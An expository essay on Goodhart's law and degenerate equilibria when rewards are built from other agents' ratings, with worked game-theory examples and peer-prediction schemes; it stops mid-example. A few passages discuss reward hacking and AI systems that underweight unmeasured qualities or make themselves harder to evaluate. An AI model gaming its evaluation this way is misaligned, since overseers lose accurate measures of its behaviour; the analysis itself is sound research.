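# Popularity and rank as rewards: when empty or uniform behaviour scores best

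## Goodhart's law when the measure is made of other agents' behaviour

Many institutions reward people for how other people treat them. Ride-hailing drivers depend on ratings from passengers, researchers depend on citations from other researchers, and contestants in a forecasting tournament win by finishing ahead of one another. Some developers of language models similarly reward a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give. These rewards are based on popularity metrics or similar scores, all computed from what agents do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a firm or a program.

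Scores based on other agents' behaviour are easy to collect and often informative. But because the agents produce the scores themselves, they may do best by ignoring what the designer wanted them to judge. For example, they may all give each other top marks, all give bottom marks, all repeat the same answer, or all do nothing.

People usually discuss failed metrics under the name of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" as soon as somebody uses it to control events. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, attributes the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who generalised the idea in 1997. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*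 examined the spread of audits through British universities.

The regularities Goodhart had in mind linked the quantity of money in an economy to total incomes, and so to inflation. In the early 1970s central banks wanted an intermediate target they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of an account in Goodhart's own voice, adds that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. In it, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

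Goodhart's original case, the quantity of money, already concerned a measure made of other people's choices, since it depends heavily on how much banks decide to lend. But nobody paid the banks according to the total. With popularity rewards, the agents whose choices make up the measure also receive the reward that depends on it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the adage covers. In each, someone has a goal they cannot observe directly, so they act on a proxy. Manheim's draft for a later paper, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, uses height as a proxy for basketball skill to illustrate three of them.

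Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. Height, for example, is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability, so a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who may be much shorter.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values so extreme that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

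In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the goal, and the intervention breaks the correlation. A person who takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, with its own goals, who exploits the first agent's reliance on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which the authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Every reward that depends on popularity risks a similar effect, because the designer supplies the incentive and the agents look for the easiest way to earn it.

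Each breeder could work alone, but a driver needs passengers to raise their rating. When a score consists of other agents' actions, what one agent can gain depends on what the others are doing. The four mechanisms mostly don't cover this dependence.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds five failures to the list, all from systems in which several agents each optimise a metric. In accidental steering, agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, as when fishing fleets in separate regions each take a catch that looks safe locally and the whole fish population collapses. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; scientists competing for a fixed pool of grants can spend so much effort on applications that research suffers. In adversarial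 optimisation, an opponent steers towards situations where the victim's model of the world works worst. In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides evidence. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the machine or the data on which the victim depends, and so changes what the victim does.

In a closely related example from Manheim, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars, although nothing about the book had changed.

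Manheim also names gaps in the list, and popularity rewards fall into two of them: coordinated action by several agents to manipulate a system, and metrics that a system validates partly on its own outputs. An example of the second is a crime forecast that leads to more police in a district, who then find more crime. Popularity rewards also don't quite fit Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure, in which an agent ends up damaging its own outcome because of what others do. If everyone gives everyone five stars, the agents may all collect the full reward, while only the person who wanted to learn something from the ratings loses out.

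### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

Game theory describes situations in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. A shared restaurant bill is a simple example.

Six people agree to split the bill equally. Each can order a plain dish, which costs 30 and is worth 45 to the diner, or a fancy dish, which costs 60 and is worth 65. A *strategy* is a plan for what to do, here "plain" or "fancy". When agents observe something before they act, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Here it is the value of the meal minus the diner's share of the bill.

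Someone eating alone would order the plain dish, which gives a utility of 15, compared with 5 for the fancy dish. When six people split the bill equally, ordering fancy adds 30 to the total but only 5 to the orderer's share, and the orderer gets 20 more enjoyment. A *best response* is a strategy that gives an agent the highest utility available, given the others' strategies. Ordering fancy is the best response both when the other five order plain (30 against 15) and when they order fancy (5 against −10). A strategy that beats the alternatives whatever the others do is a *dominant strategy*.

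A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The only equilibrium at this table is for all six diners to order fancy dishes. Each then gets a utility of 5, although each would have got 15 if all six had ordered plain dishes.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004), in *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, ran an experiment with groups of six at a restaurant near the Technion in Israel. Diners who paid for themselves ordered food worth 37.3 shekels on average. Those who split the bill ordered 50.9 shekels' worth, and those who ate free ordered 82.3. Yet when the experimenters asked some diners beforehand how they would prefer to pay, 80% chose to pay individually. People can follow the strategy that a set of rules rewards even when they dislike the rules and foresee the result.

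The experimenters also tested whether diners held back out of concern for the others at the table. They added a condition in which each person paid one sixth of their own meal and the experimenter paid the rest. Ordering more cost the diner the same as under an even split, but cost their companions nothing. Orders averaged 57.4 shekels, not significantly more than under the even split. Only twelve people took part in this condition, so it is weak evidence that consideration for others played no role.

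A game can have more than one equilibrium and no dominant strategy. Suppose instead that each of the six pays for their own meal, and that the restaurant takes 20 off every meal if the whole table orders the same dish. When the other five all order the same dish, a diner does best to order it too, so all plain and all fancy are both Nash equilibria. Six plain dishes leave everyone with 35 and six fancy dishes leave everyone with 25, but a table that has settled on fancy can stay there, since one person who switches to plain loses the discount and drops to 15.

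### Count, rank and agreement

The discount for identical orders is an example of *agreement utility*, a reward for giving the same report as other agents. Two other kinds of reward matter as much for popularity metrics. Under *count utility*, an agent's reward equals the amount of approval it receives. Under *rank utility*, the reward depends on how the agent ranks against the others.

Take ten agents who rate each other from 1 to 5, and write $r_{ji}$ for the mark that agent $j$ gives agent $i$. The count utility of agent $i$ is the sum of the marks that the other nine give it:

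$$u_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ji}$$

An agent's marks can total at most 45, and all ten agents can reach 45 together. Under a rank utility, the designer pays a prize of 100 to the agent with the highest total, split equally if there is a tie. The ten payments always add up to 100, so one agent can gain only if another loses. Under an agreement utility, each agent reports a number in answer to some outside question and earns the fraction of the other nine who reported the same number. All ten can earn the maximum of 1 by reporting the same number, whatever the right answer is.

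These differences determine what an agent can gain from its own ratings of others. The marks an agent gives do not appear in its own count utility. Under rank utility, giving a rival a low mark may improve the agent's own position. Under agreement utility, an agent's own report directly determines its reward.

People respond to such changes even when the rest of the game stays the same. Gneezy and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist James Andreoni with a public goods game, in which members of a group choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits all of them. Andreoni kept the strategies and token payoffs of the ordinary game but paid players money according to how their token earnings ranked. Cooperation dropped significantly, though it did not disappear. A group can earn more in total by cooperating in the ordinary game, but payment by rank removes that gain, and a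 contribution mostly helps competitors.

Real systems mix rewards for count, rank and agreement. A seller may earn money in proportion to good reviews and also a bonus for appearing first in a list, which combines count with rank. A panel of reviewers whose employer checks how often they concur receives agreement utility in addition to any other reward. Analysing the components separately is still useful, because a change that discourages one kind of empty behaviour can encourage another.

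### Thermometers and star ratings

A thermometer can be wrong in many ways. It may be noisy, or it may read two degrees high, or it may stop working in a severe frost. Manheim and Garrabrant use a wind gauge to make the point about extremes: above the wind speed for which its makers designed it, the instrument may systematically read too low. In all these cases one can write the reading as

$$M = T + e$$

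with $T$ for the true temperature and $e$ for the error. The error may be large, but $T$ remains in the formula, and nobody has to want it there.

A popularity score has a different structure. Let $w$ be the state of the world, for instance how good a restaurant really is. Each agent $i$ observes a signal $s_i$, which is its private evidence about $w$, such as one evening's meal. It then chooses an action $a_i(s_i)$, and the designer computes the score from the actions:

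$$M = f(a_1(s_1), a_2(s_2), \ldots, a_n(s_n))$$

The state of the world affects the score only through the agents' signals, and only if their actions depend on those signals. Suppose each agent adopts an uninformative strategy, one whose output does not depend on its signal, and gives five stars whatever it ate. Then $M = f(5, 5, \ldots, 5)$, the maximum score, whether the restaurant is superb or terrible.

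When a score is made of agents' ratings, their incentives determine whether they settle on empty or uniform ratings. If they do, and none of them can gain by changing strategy alone, the result is a degenerate equilibrium. This outcome isn't guaranteed, and honest ratings may also form an equilibrium. But it is possible because the score depends on the agents' own strategies, whereas a thermometer reading does not.

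Someone whose pay depends on a thermometer reading can hold a candle under the bulb, but that is tampering, and an inspector with a second thermometer can expose it. A user who gives five stars, by contrast, is using the rating system in the ordinary way. Fake reviews leave traces, such as accounts that belong to nobody, but the ratings in a degenerate equilibrium can all come from real customers after real visits. To detect the problem, the designer needs ground truth, meaning a measurement of the restaurant that does not come from the agents whose reward is at stake.

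The windmill example in Manheim and Garrabrant illustrates a related but different case. A planner measures the wind in a valley, finds it strong, and builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind. The earlier measurements no longer predict the wind speed, because the windmills changed it, but a gauge in the valley would still measure the slower wind correctly. Uniform five-star ratings differ because they change the score while the food stays the same.

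Sometimes popularity is the quantity of interest. A radio station that wants to know which songs its listeners like can reasonably count requests. But requests show what listeners like only while listeners have no other reason to make them. If the station starts paying people for requesting the song that most others request, the count will record guesses about what other people will request.

### Heavy tails and missing dimensions

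Most mathematical work on Goodhart's law concerns a single optimiser with a fixed proxy. Two lines of this work are especially useful for comparison. One attributes the proxy's failure to rare but very large errors, and the other to unmeasured qualities.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They imagine someone keeping only the top fraction by $M$ from a large pool of candidates, such as research papers, plans or trained models, and ask whether $M$ and $G$ are still correlated among the candidates that remain.

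With independent, normally distributed goal and error, the correlation does shrink towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. Matters are worse when the goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law, a distribution in which huge values are uncommon but far from negligible. Let $m$ be the bar that candidates have to clear. Once $m$ is high enough that every candidate needs a large error to pass, the average measured score of those that pass with true quality $g$ is

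$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

where $\beta$, which is greater than 3, describes how quickly the tail of the error distribution thins out. The expression falls as $g$ rises. A worse candidate needed a bigger error to clear the bar, and under a power law those who needed a bigger error overshoot by more on average. Among the survivors, then, a higher score goes with lower quality, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart effect.

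When errors are thick-tailed, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the pool than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal over the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, this limit is roughly the top half. Lowering it to the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation still vanishes under strong selection, but the expected goal keeps rising. They call this case "benign". They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum.

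Some of this applies to popularity. When raters are sincere but imperfect, the top of a chart will contain lucky entries. If people also copy each other's choices, early luck can grow into very large differences in popularity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that feedback between an algorithm and its users may generate heavy tails. In one of their toy simulations, a recommender changes what its user wants, and the test used to choose the recommender underestimates how much. Out of 100,000 versions, the one with the best test score scored 986 on the true goal, where the highest score was 56,539.

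Heavy-tailed error cannot explain uniform ratings, however. If every restaurant has five stars, then $M = 5$ and $\xi = 5 - G$. This error is bounded, so it has no heavy tail, and a designer who checked the ratings only for outliers would find nothing wrong. The error also depends completely on the goal, because it cancels the goal exactly. A gentler threshold does not help, because all the restaurants score the same. The benign result for dependent errors does not cover this case either, because it requires the error to vary less than the goal, and here the two vary equally.

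The account that stresses unmeasured qualities starts from effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a well-known economic model of employees with several tasks to the training of AI systems. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. They summarise the agent's incentives with a distortion index, the ratio between the weight the agent in effect puts on a dimension and the weight the designer would want. For a measured dimension $i$ the index is

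$$D_i = \lambda \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

where $r_i$ is the weight in the reward, $w_i$ is the designer's true weight, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward and not the designer's goal drives behaviour. For an unmeasured dimension only $1 - \lambda$ remains. Unmeasured dimensions therefore always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into them.

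This explains much of how chasing votes changes behaviour. If diners notice the decor and cannot see the kitchen, a restaurant that depends on ratings will spend on decor. It does not explain why the diners would stop reporting what they saw. The "equilibrium" of the title is one agent's best response to a fixed evaluator, but in a popularity system the evaluators also act strategically. Wang and Huang's remedy of evaluating more dimensions makes sense when the evaluator is fixed. If raters give full marks regardless, however, they will also give full marks on a new question about hygiene.

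Their paper does contain a conjecture closer to this case. They call the setting with fixed evaluation the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, in which the agent spends resources on making itself harder to evaluate. They suspect that agents move from the first regime to the second at some threshold of capability, but they have only a partial argument for this and leave settings with several agents to future work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that optimise a learned score, also excluded adversarial Goodhart from its results, on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately.

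Agents who rate one another control the evaluation from the start, so they have no such threshold to cross. Giving the same mark every time takes less skill than judging well, and a simple learning program can learn to do it by trial and error.

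## Degenerate equilibria defined, with a worked rating game

Three agents, A, B and C, rate one another's work on a scale from 0 to 1. The true quality of the work is 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, and anyone who examines it carefully sees the exact value. Nobody rates their own work. An agent's popularity, $P$, is the mean of the two marks it receives. With $r_{ji}$ again standing for the mark that agent $j$ gives agent $i$,

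$$P_A = \frac{r_{BA} + r_{CA}}{2}$$

and the formulas for B and C have the same form. If all three report what they see, A gets 0.9 from both colleagues, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.1. Popularity then equals quality, which is all the designer could ask for.

Scores of this kind can work well when no reward depends on them. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models mark each other's answers from 1 to 10, and took the mean mark from the other eleven as each model's score. These scores had a correlation with the models' accuracy of 0.904 on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 0.873 on 611 school mathematics problems. The marks that models gave their own answers had a correlation of only 0.538 on TruthfulQA, so it makes sense to leave self-ratings out.

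### Paying agents for their popularity

Suppose the designer now sets each agent's reward equal to its popularity, so that $u_i = P_i$. This is count utility divided by the number of raters, and the division doesn't change anyone's incentives.

The marks an agent gives don't affect its own count utility, so no agent can gain by changing them, and every possible set of marks is a Nash equilibrium. This includes honest marks, all ones, all zeros and random marks.

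Designers of peer awards often aim for this separation between the marks an agent gives and the reward it gets. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, call a mechanism impartial if a participant's report cannot affect that participant's own chance of winning. Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Incentive-Compatible Classification*, define incentive compatibility in essentially the same way. Count utility meets this condition without any special design. An impartial rule removes the reason to lie about a colleague without adding a reason to find out the truth.

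That matters as soon as looking takes effort. Let $c$ be the cost to an agent of examining its two colleagues' work. An agent who looks and reports honestly gets $P_i - c$, and an agent who gives the same mark to everybody without looking gets $P_i$. The difference is $c$ whatever the other two do, so honest rating is strictly worse than any constant rating, however small the cost. These are the payoffs when all three agents behave alike:

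| Marks that everyone gives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $0.9 - c$ | $0.5 - c$ | $0.1 - c$ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that agents care only about their popularity and their effort. Someone who takes enough satisfaction in judging fairly will still look.

All three agents do better when every mark is 1 than when marks are honest, and C gains most. Giving all ones is also the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since no other set of marks gives anyone a payoff above 1. But so far an agent has no reason to choose 1 over 0, because both marks take the same effort and the choice affects only the other two agents.

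Reciprocity can give A a reason to award high marks. Suppose A gives its marks first, and B and C then each raise their mark for A by $\rho$ for every unit A gave them. One more unit for B brings A an extra $\rho/2$ in popularity. If $\rho$ is above zero, A's best choice is to give everyone 1, however good or bad their work is.

In a single round, B has no reason to reciprocate, because B's marks do not affect B's own reward either. Any reciprocity has to come from something else, such as repeated dealings or resentment. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) suggest that some eBay sellers who answered a buyer's complaint with one of their own were probably angry, and that some may have wanted future buyers to see that they retaliate.

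### Paying agents for being more popular than the others

The designer might instead want the agents to compete, and pay each one the difference between its own popularity and the mean popularity of the other two:

$$u_A = P_A - \frac{P_B + P_C}{2}$$

This rank utility accounts for how far apart the agents are as well as their order. If everyone rates honestly, A earns $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, B earns $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and C earns $0.1 - 0.7 = -0.6$.

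An agent's own marks now affect its reward. If A raises its mark for B by one unit, $P_B$ rises by 1/2, because B's popularity is the mean of two marks. The mean popularity of A's rivals then rises by 1/4, and A's reward falls by the same amount. This is true whatever B and C do, and however good B's work is. Giving 0 to everyone is therefore strictly better than giving anything else, even when looking takes no effort. As Babichenko and colleagues put it, harsh criticism of everybody is a dominant strategy for an agent who wants to maximise its relative rating.

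The payoffs below assume that looking is free. The middle row shows each agent's payoff for switching to zeros while the other two stay honest.

| Marks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| This agent alone gives zeros | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| All three give zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent, including A, gains by switching alone. When all three have switched, A has lost 0.6 compared with honesty, B is back where it started, and C, the worst agent, has gained 0.6. At the shared restaurant table, by contrast, everyone lost.

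The payoffs in each set of marks add up to zero, since each agent's popularity counts once in its own favour and half against each of the other two. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that any two-person game also becomes zero-sum when the players care about relative payoffs, because a result that gave them $u_1$ and $u_2$ now gives them $u_1 - u_2$ and $u_2 - u_1$. Since the total is always zero, no set of marks can give every agent more than honest marks do, unless it saves them effort. If looking takes effort, B also prefers all zeros to honest rating, because it gets 0 instead of $-c$. Two of the three agents would then vote against returning to honest marks.

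A zero-sum reward leads to bottom marks only in some games. According to *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), every symmetric zero-sum game for two players is the relative version of some ordinary game, so relative rewards are compatible with many kinds of behaviour. The bottom marks here result from how marks enter the score. If all three agents gave only marks of 1, each would also get 0, but an agent who then lowered both its marks to 0 would gain 1/2.

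The incentive to mark rivals down weakens as the group grows. With $n$ agents, one unit on a rival's mark costs the rater

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}$$

which is 1/4 for three agents, but only 1/81 for ten. Reciprocity weakens more slowly. If colleagues return a share $\rho$ of what they receive, one more unit for a rival brings the rater $\rho/(n-1)$. Generosity therefore pays once $\rho$ exceeds $1/(n-1)$. Three agents would have to return more than half of each favour to make that happen, but in a group of 101 more than one hundredth is enough. Rewards for relative standing can thus lead to inflated marks in a large community whose members return favours.

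*A Reputation-Based Model for Decision-Making in Online Social Networks* (2014) describes a similar trade-off for "likes". Each like a user gives slightly lowers their own standing relative to their peers, so users benefit from liking people who already like them often. As likes become more common across the network, users who exchange them gain less and less from each new one.

A prize for the most popular agent gives agents a reason to mark down only rivals who could win. Olckers and Walsh discuss three colleagues who nominate each other for an award. Colleagues b and c are tied with two nominations each, and c can win outright by not nominating b. But c can safely nominate a, who is too far behind to win. Under the relative utility above, marking down a weak rival helps an agent as much as marking down a strong one, so everybody gets zeros.

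### The definition

The all-ones outcome under count utility and the all-zeros outcome under relative utility are both degenerate equilibria. Let $\sigma_i$ be agent $i$'s strategy, which assigns a set of marks to every signal $s$ the agent might receive, and let $\sigma_{-i}$ be the strategies of the others. The strategies form a degenerate equilibrium if two conditions hold for every agent $i$:

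$$\sigma_i(s) = \sigma_i(s') \quad \text{for all signals } s, s'$$

$$u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \geq u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every other strategy } \sigma_i'$$

The first condition makes every strategy uninformative, and the second makes the set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The payoff $u_i$ includes any effort or expense of getting the signal.

Agents may also randomise. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls a strategy uninformed if it produces the same distribution of reports for every signal, so an agent who picks 0 or 1 by tossing a coin is uninformed too. Under this definition, the first condition compares the probabilities of marks instead of the marks themselves.

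A degenerate equilibrium is uniformly maximal if every agent gives the top mark whatever it observes, and uniformly minimal if every agent gives the bottom mark. It is empty if the agents take no action at all. Under count utility, even the small effort of filling in a form makes submitting nothing the best choice.

Under relative utility, the appeal of silence depends on how the designer treats missing marks. Suppose the designer leaves them out of the mean, and B honestly gives A 0.9. A's popularity is then 0.9 if C doesn't rate A and 0.45 if C gives A a zero, so rivals have a reason to rate each other. Babichenko and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1 and treat a missing review as a 0. Silence then counts as a neutral opinion, and a hostile rater can still do more damage by writing a negative review.

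### Existence, payoff and reach

People who warn about degenerate equilibria may be claiming that such an equilibrium exists, that it rewards agents more than honesty does, or that agents will reach it. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and the rating game shows that some can be true when others are false.

| Reward and marks | Is it an equilibrium? | Payoffs compared with honest marks |
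|---|---|---|
| Count utility, all 1 | Yes | Higher for everyone |
| Count utility, all 0 | Yes | Lower for everyone, if $c$ is below 0.1 |
| Relative utility, all 0 | Yes, and 0 is strictly dominant | Lower for A (if $c$ is below 0.6), higher for C |
| Relative utility, all 1 | No | The same as for all 0 |

To show that a degenerate equilibrium exists, one writes down the rewards and checks that no agent could gain by changing its strategy. This needs no data, except to confirm that the rewards are the ones the agents really face. But the existence of such an equilibrium is a weak reason to reject a scheme, because it would rule out all of peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people by comparing their reports with those of others. Shnayder and colleagues note that these schemes always have an uninformative equilibrium. The intuition, given in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited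 Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), is that if nobody else's report depends on what they saw, an agent can earn a reward for coordinating with them but not for being accurate.

The payoff claim requires comparing each agent's payoff with its payoff under honesty. If looking takes little effort, every agent would like to leave the all-zeros equilibrium under count utility, but none can improve its own score by moving first. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists such stable but inadequate equilibria under coordination failures, and notes that escape can be difficult even for agents who share goals. With all ones, by contrast, the agents are content and only the designer objects. Shnayder and colleagues warn that when an uninformative equilibrium pays more than the truth, people who would otherwise have been honest may start to misreport.

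An equilibrium's higher payoff does not guarantee that agents will reach it. In laboratory coordination games, groups have often settled on a safe equilibrium although another would have paid everyone more. A claim that agents will reach a particular equilibrium needs support from observed play, or at least from a believable model of how agents change their behaviour over time.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, judge equilibria by their stability. They argue that because noise is unavoidable in practice, we should expect only equilibria that agents return to after a small disturbance. In their model, where agents are rewarded for agreeing with a peer, a slightly unbalanced standard for what counts as "high" drifts until everybody gives the same answer.

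By this test, all zeros under relative utility is a strong candidate. An agent who gives a slightly higher mark loses utility and returns to zero, and the same incentive leads honest raters to lower their marks. Count utility gives a less definite prediction. Looking reduces an agent's utility, so agents have a reason not to look, but if the group's marks drift from 1 to 0.8, nothing pushes them back up unless the agents reciprocate.

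The evidence from people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies of peer prediction in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues think the evidence that people can end up in the wrong equilibrium is compelling. They add that one of the studies that found truthful reporting offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one.

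In their survey, Olckers and Walsh report that workers competing for promotion lower their colleagues' grades, and that participants in laboratory contests sabotage one another. These findings support the direction of the prediction for competitive ratings, but fall well short of showing that everybody gets zeros. Olckers and Walsh also note that participants make mistakes, favour friends and relatives, and can struggle to work out the best manipulation.

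### Uniform marks and extreme marks

Marks are uniform when everyone gives everyone the same mark, and extreme when they are at either end of the scale. These two properties are easy to confuse because all ones and all zeros have both.

If all three agents always give 0.5, their marks are uniform but not extreme. Under count utility with a deduction for looking, this is a degenerate equilibrium, like any other constant mark. Bolton and colleagues mention a "centrality bias" in managers' ratings of their staff, alongside the better-known leniency bias, so a designer who watches only for suspiciously high or low averages could miss a real problem.

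Extreme marks, however, can be very informative. Suppose each agent gives 1 to the better of its two colleagues and 0 to the worse. A then receives two ones, B receives a one from A and a zero from C, and C receives two zeros. The popularities are 1, 0.5 and 0, which rank the agents correctly but slightly exaggerate the distances between them.

Voters face a similar incentive under score voting, where they give each candidate a number from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) observes that voters can maximise their influence by using only zeros and ones. A result in *Preference Intensity Representation* implies that intermediate scores make no difference in a large election of strategic voters, but the result does not hold for small electorates. These voters exaggerate, but their ballots still depend on which candidates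 they prefer.

Marks can also be uninformative when they differ. Suppose A always gives 0.2, B always gives 0.8 and C always gives 0.5, all without looking. A's popularity is then 0.65, C's is 0.5 and B's is 0.35. This ranking only reflects how strict each agent is. The harshest rater comes first because it is the only one that does not receive its own harsh marks. Olckers and Walsh describe a related problem with leaving out self-ratings. Even if two participants agree that the first is better, the second can get the higher grade if the first marks more generously.

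The reverse pattern, in which high scorers mark harshly, is not necessarily a sign of sabotage. Margalit and colleagues found a correlation of −0.685 between how generously their models marked and how well they scored. Honest raters in the three-agent game show the same pattern. A gives 0.3 on average because both its colleagues are worse, and C gives 0.7 because both its colleagues are better.

Gao and colleagues describe another way for marks to vary without giving the designer useful information. Students grading essays can see length and formatting at a glance and may base their grades on them. The grades then differ from essay to essay, and the graders may agree closely, even if none of them has read the argument.

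### Collusion, herding and worse work

Several other things can make ratings uniform or unreliable, and they call for different responses.

*Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2013) defines explicit collusion as one agent changing its truthful evaluation of another in return for a side-payment. Suppose that, under relative utility, A and B agree to give each other 1 while every other mark is 0. Each of them earns 0.25, and C earns −0.5. But A could earn 0.5 by breaking the deal and giving B a 0, so the two need a way to enforce it. A designer may be able to stop them by preventing them from communicating or paying each other. All zeros requires no deal, so even strangers who never communicate can end up there.

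Herding can make people ignore their own signals even though their reward depends on the truth. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob goes second and follows his if it agrees with Ann's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin.

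If both adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her own signal is negative. With signals that are right 70% of the time, she can be 57% confident that adopting is correct. The next person then learns nothing about her signal from her choice, and everyone after her is in the same position. This is an information cascade, and with these numbers about one cascade in four leads to the wrong choice.

Carol ignores her signal because the earlier choices are better evidence. Better information can therefore correct the group's choice, and even a little may end a cascade. If people could see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices, they would eventually settle on the right option. But in the rating game under relative utility, the agents would still give each other zeros even if they all knew that the qualities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and knew that the others knew it.

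Ratings may also get worse because the raters become tired or careless. This adds noise, but their marks still tend to be higher for better work, so averaging over more raters helps. Averaging doesn't help when every rater gives the same constant mark. Sometimes, though, uniform marks are correct. If A and B let their work slip to C's level, honest raters will give everybody 0.1, and someone who sees only the marks might suspect a degenerate equilibrium. To tell the two apart, the designer can include a piece of work whose quality is already known, such as a blank page or an excellent old entry, and check whether its mark differs from the rest.

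## Rewarding agreement: everyone gives the same report

A blank page slipped into a pile of essays works as a check because the designer already knows what mark it deserves. Many questions have no such check. Hotel guests may disagree about a breakfast without any of them being wrong, and only the owners of a washing machine know how often it breaks down. Peer prediction is meant for these cases. The designer asks several people about the same thing and pays each according to how their report compares with the others. If people who saw the same thing tend to have similar impressions, one person's honest report can stand in for the missing ground truth.

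Unlike count utility, this reward depends on an agent's own report, so an agent may have good reason to look carefully and tell the truth if its peers are honest. But if its peers all give the same report whatever they see, it has equally good reason to give that report too.

### Output agreement

The simplest scheme rewards people for giving the same answer. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same image and type words that describe it. They score when they both type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

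Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give a general definition. Two players answer the same question with responses $a_1$ and $a_2$. The designer chooses a distance $d$ between responses and a reward function $h$ that falls as the distance grows, and pays each player

$$h(d(a_1, a_2))$$

For example, two people who transcribe the same recording could each earn a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other.

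A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. They also prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more detailed answers unless the designer assumes something about what the players know. Their proof uses the case of one expert among people who see nothing. The others' reports cannot vary with the truth, so the designer cannot use them to tell the expert's right answers from wrong ones.

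Rewarding agreement may fail to elicit even common knowledge if the players start out honest and then reason about each other. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example, restated here with animals. Amanda and Ben label photographs "cat" or "dog", and each earns 1 if they agree. Of the photographs, 40% show cats, 35% show small dogs that Ben cannot tell from cats, and 25% show large dogs. Amanda always recognises a dog, but doesn't know which dogs confuse Ben.

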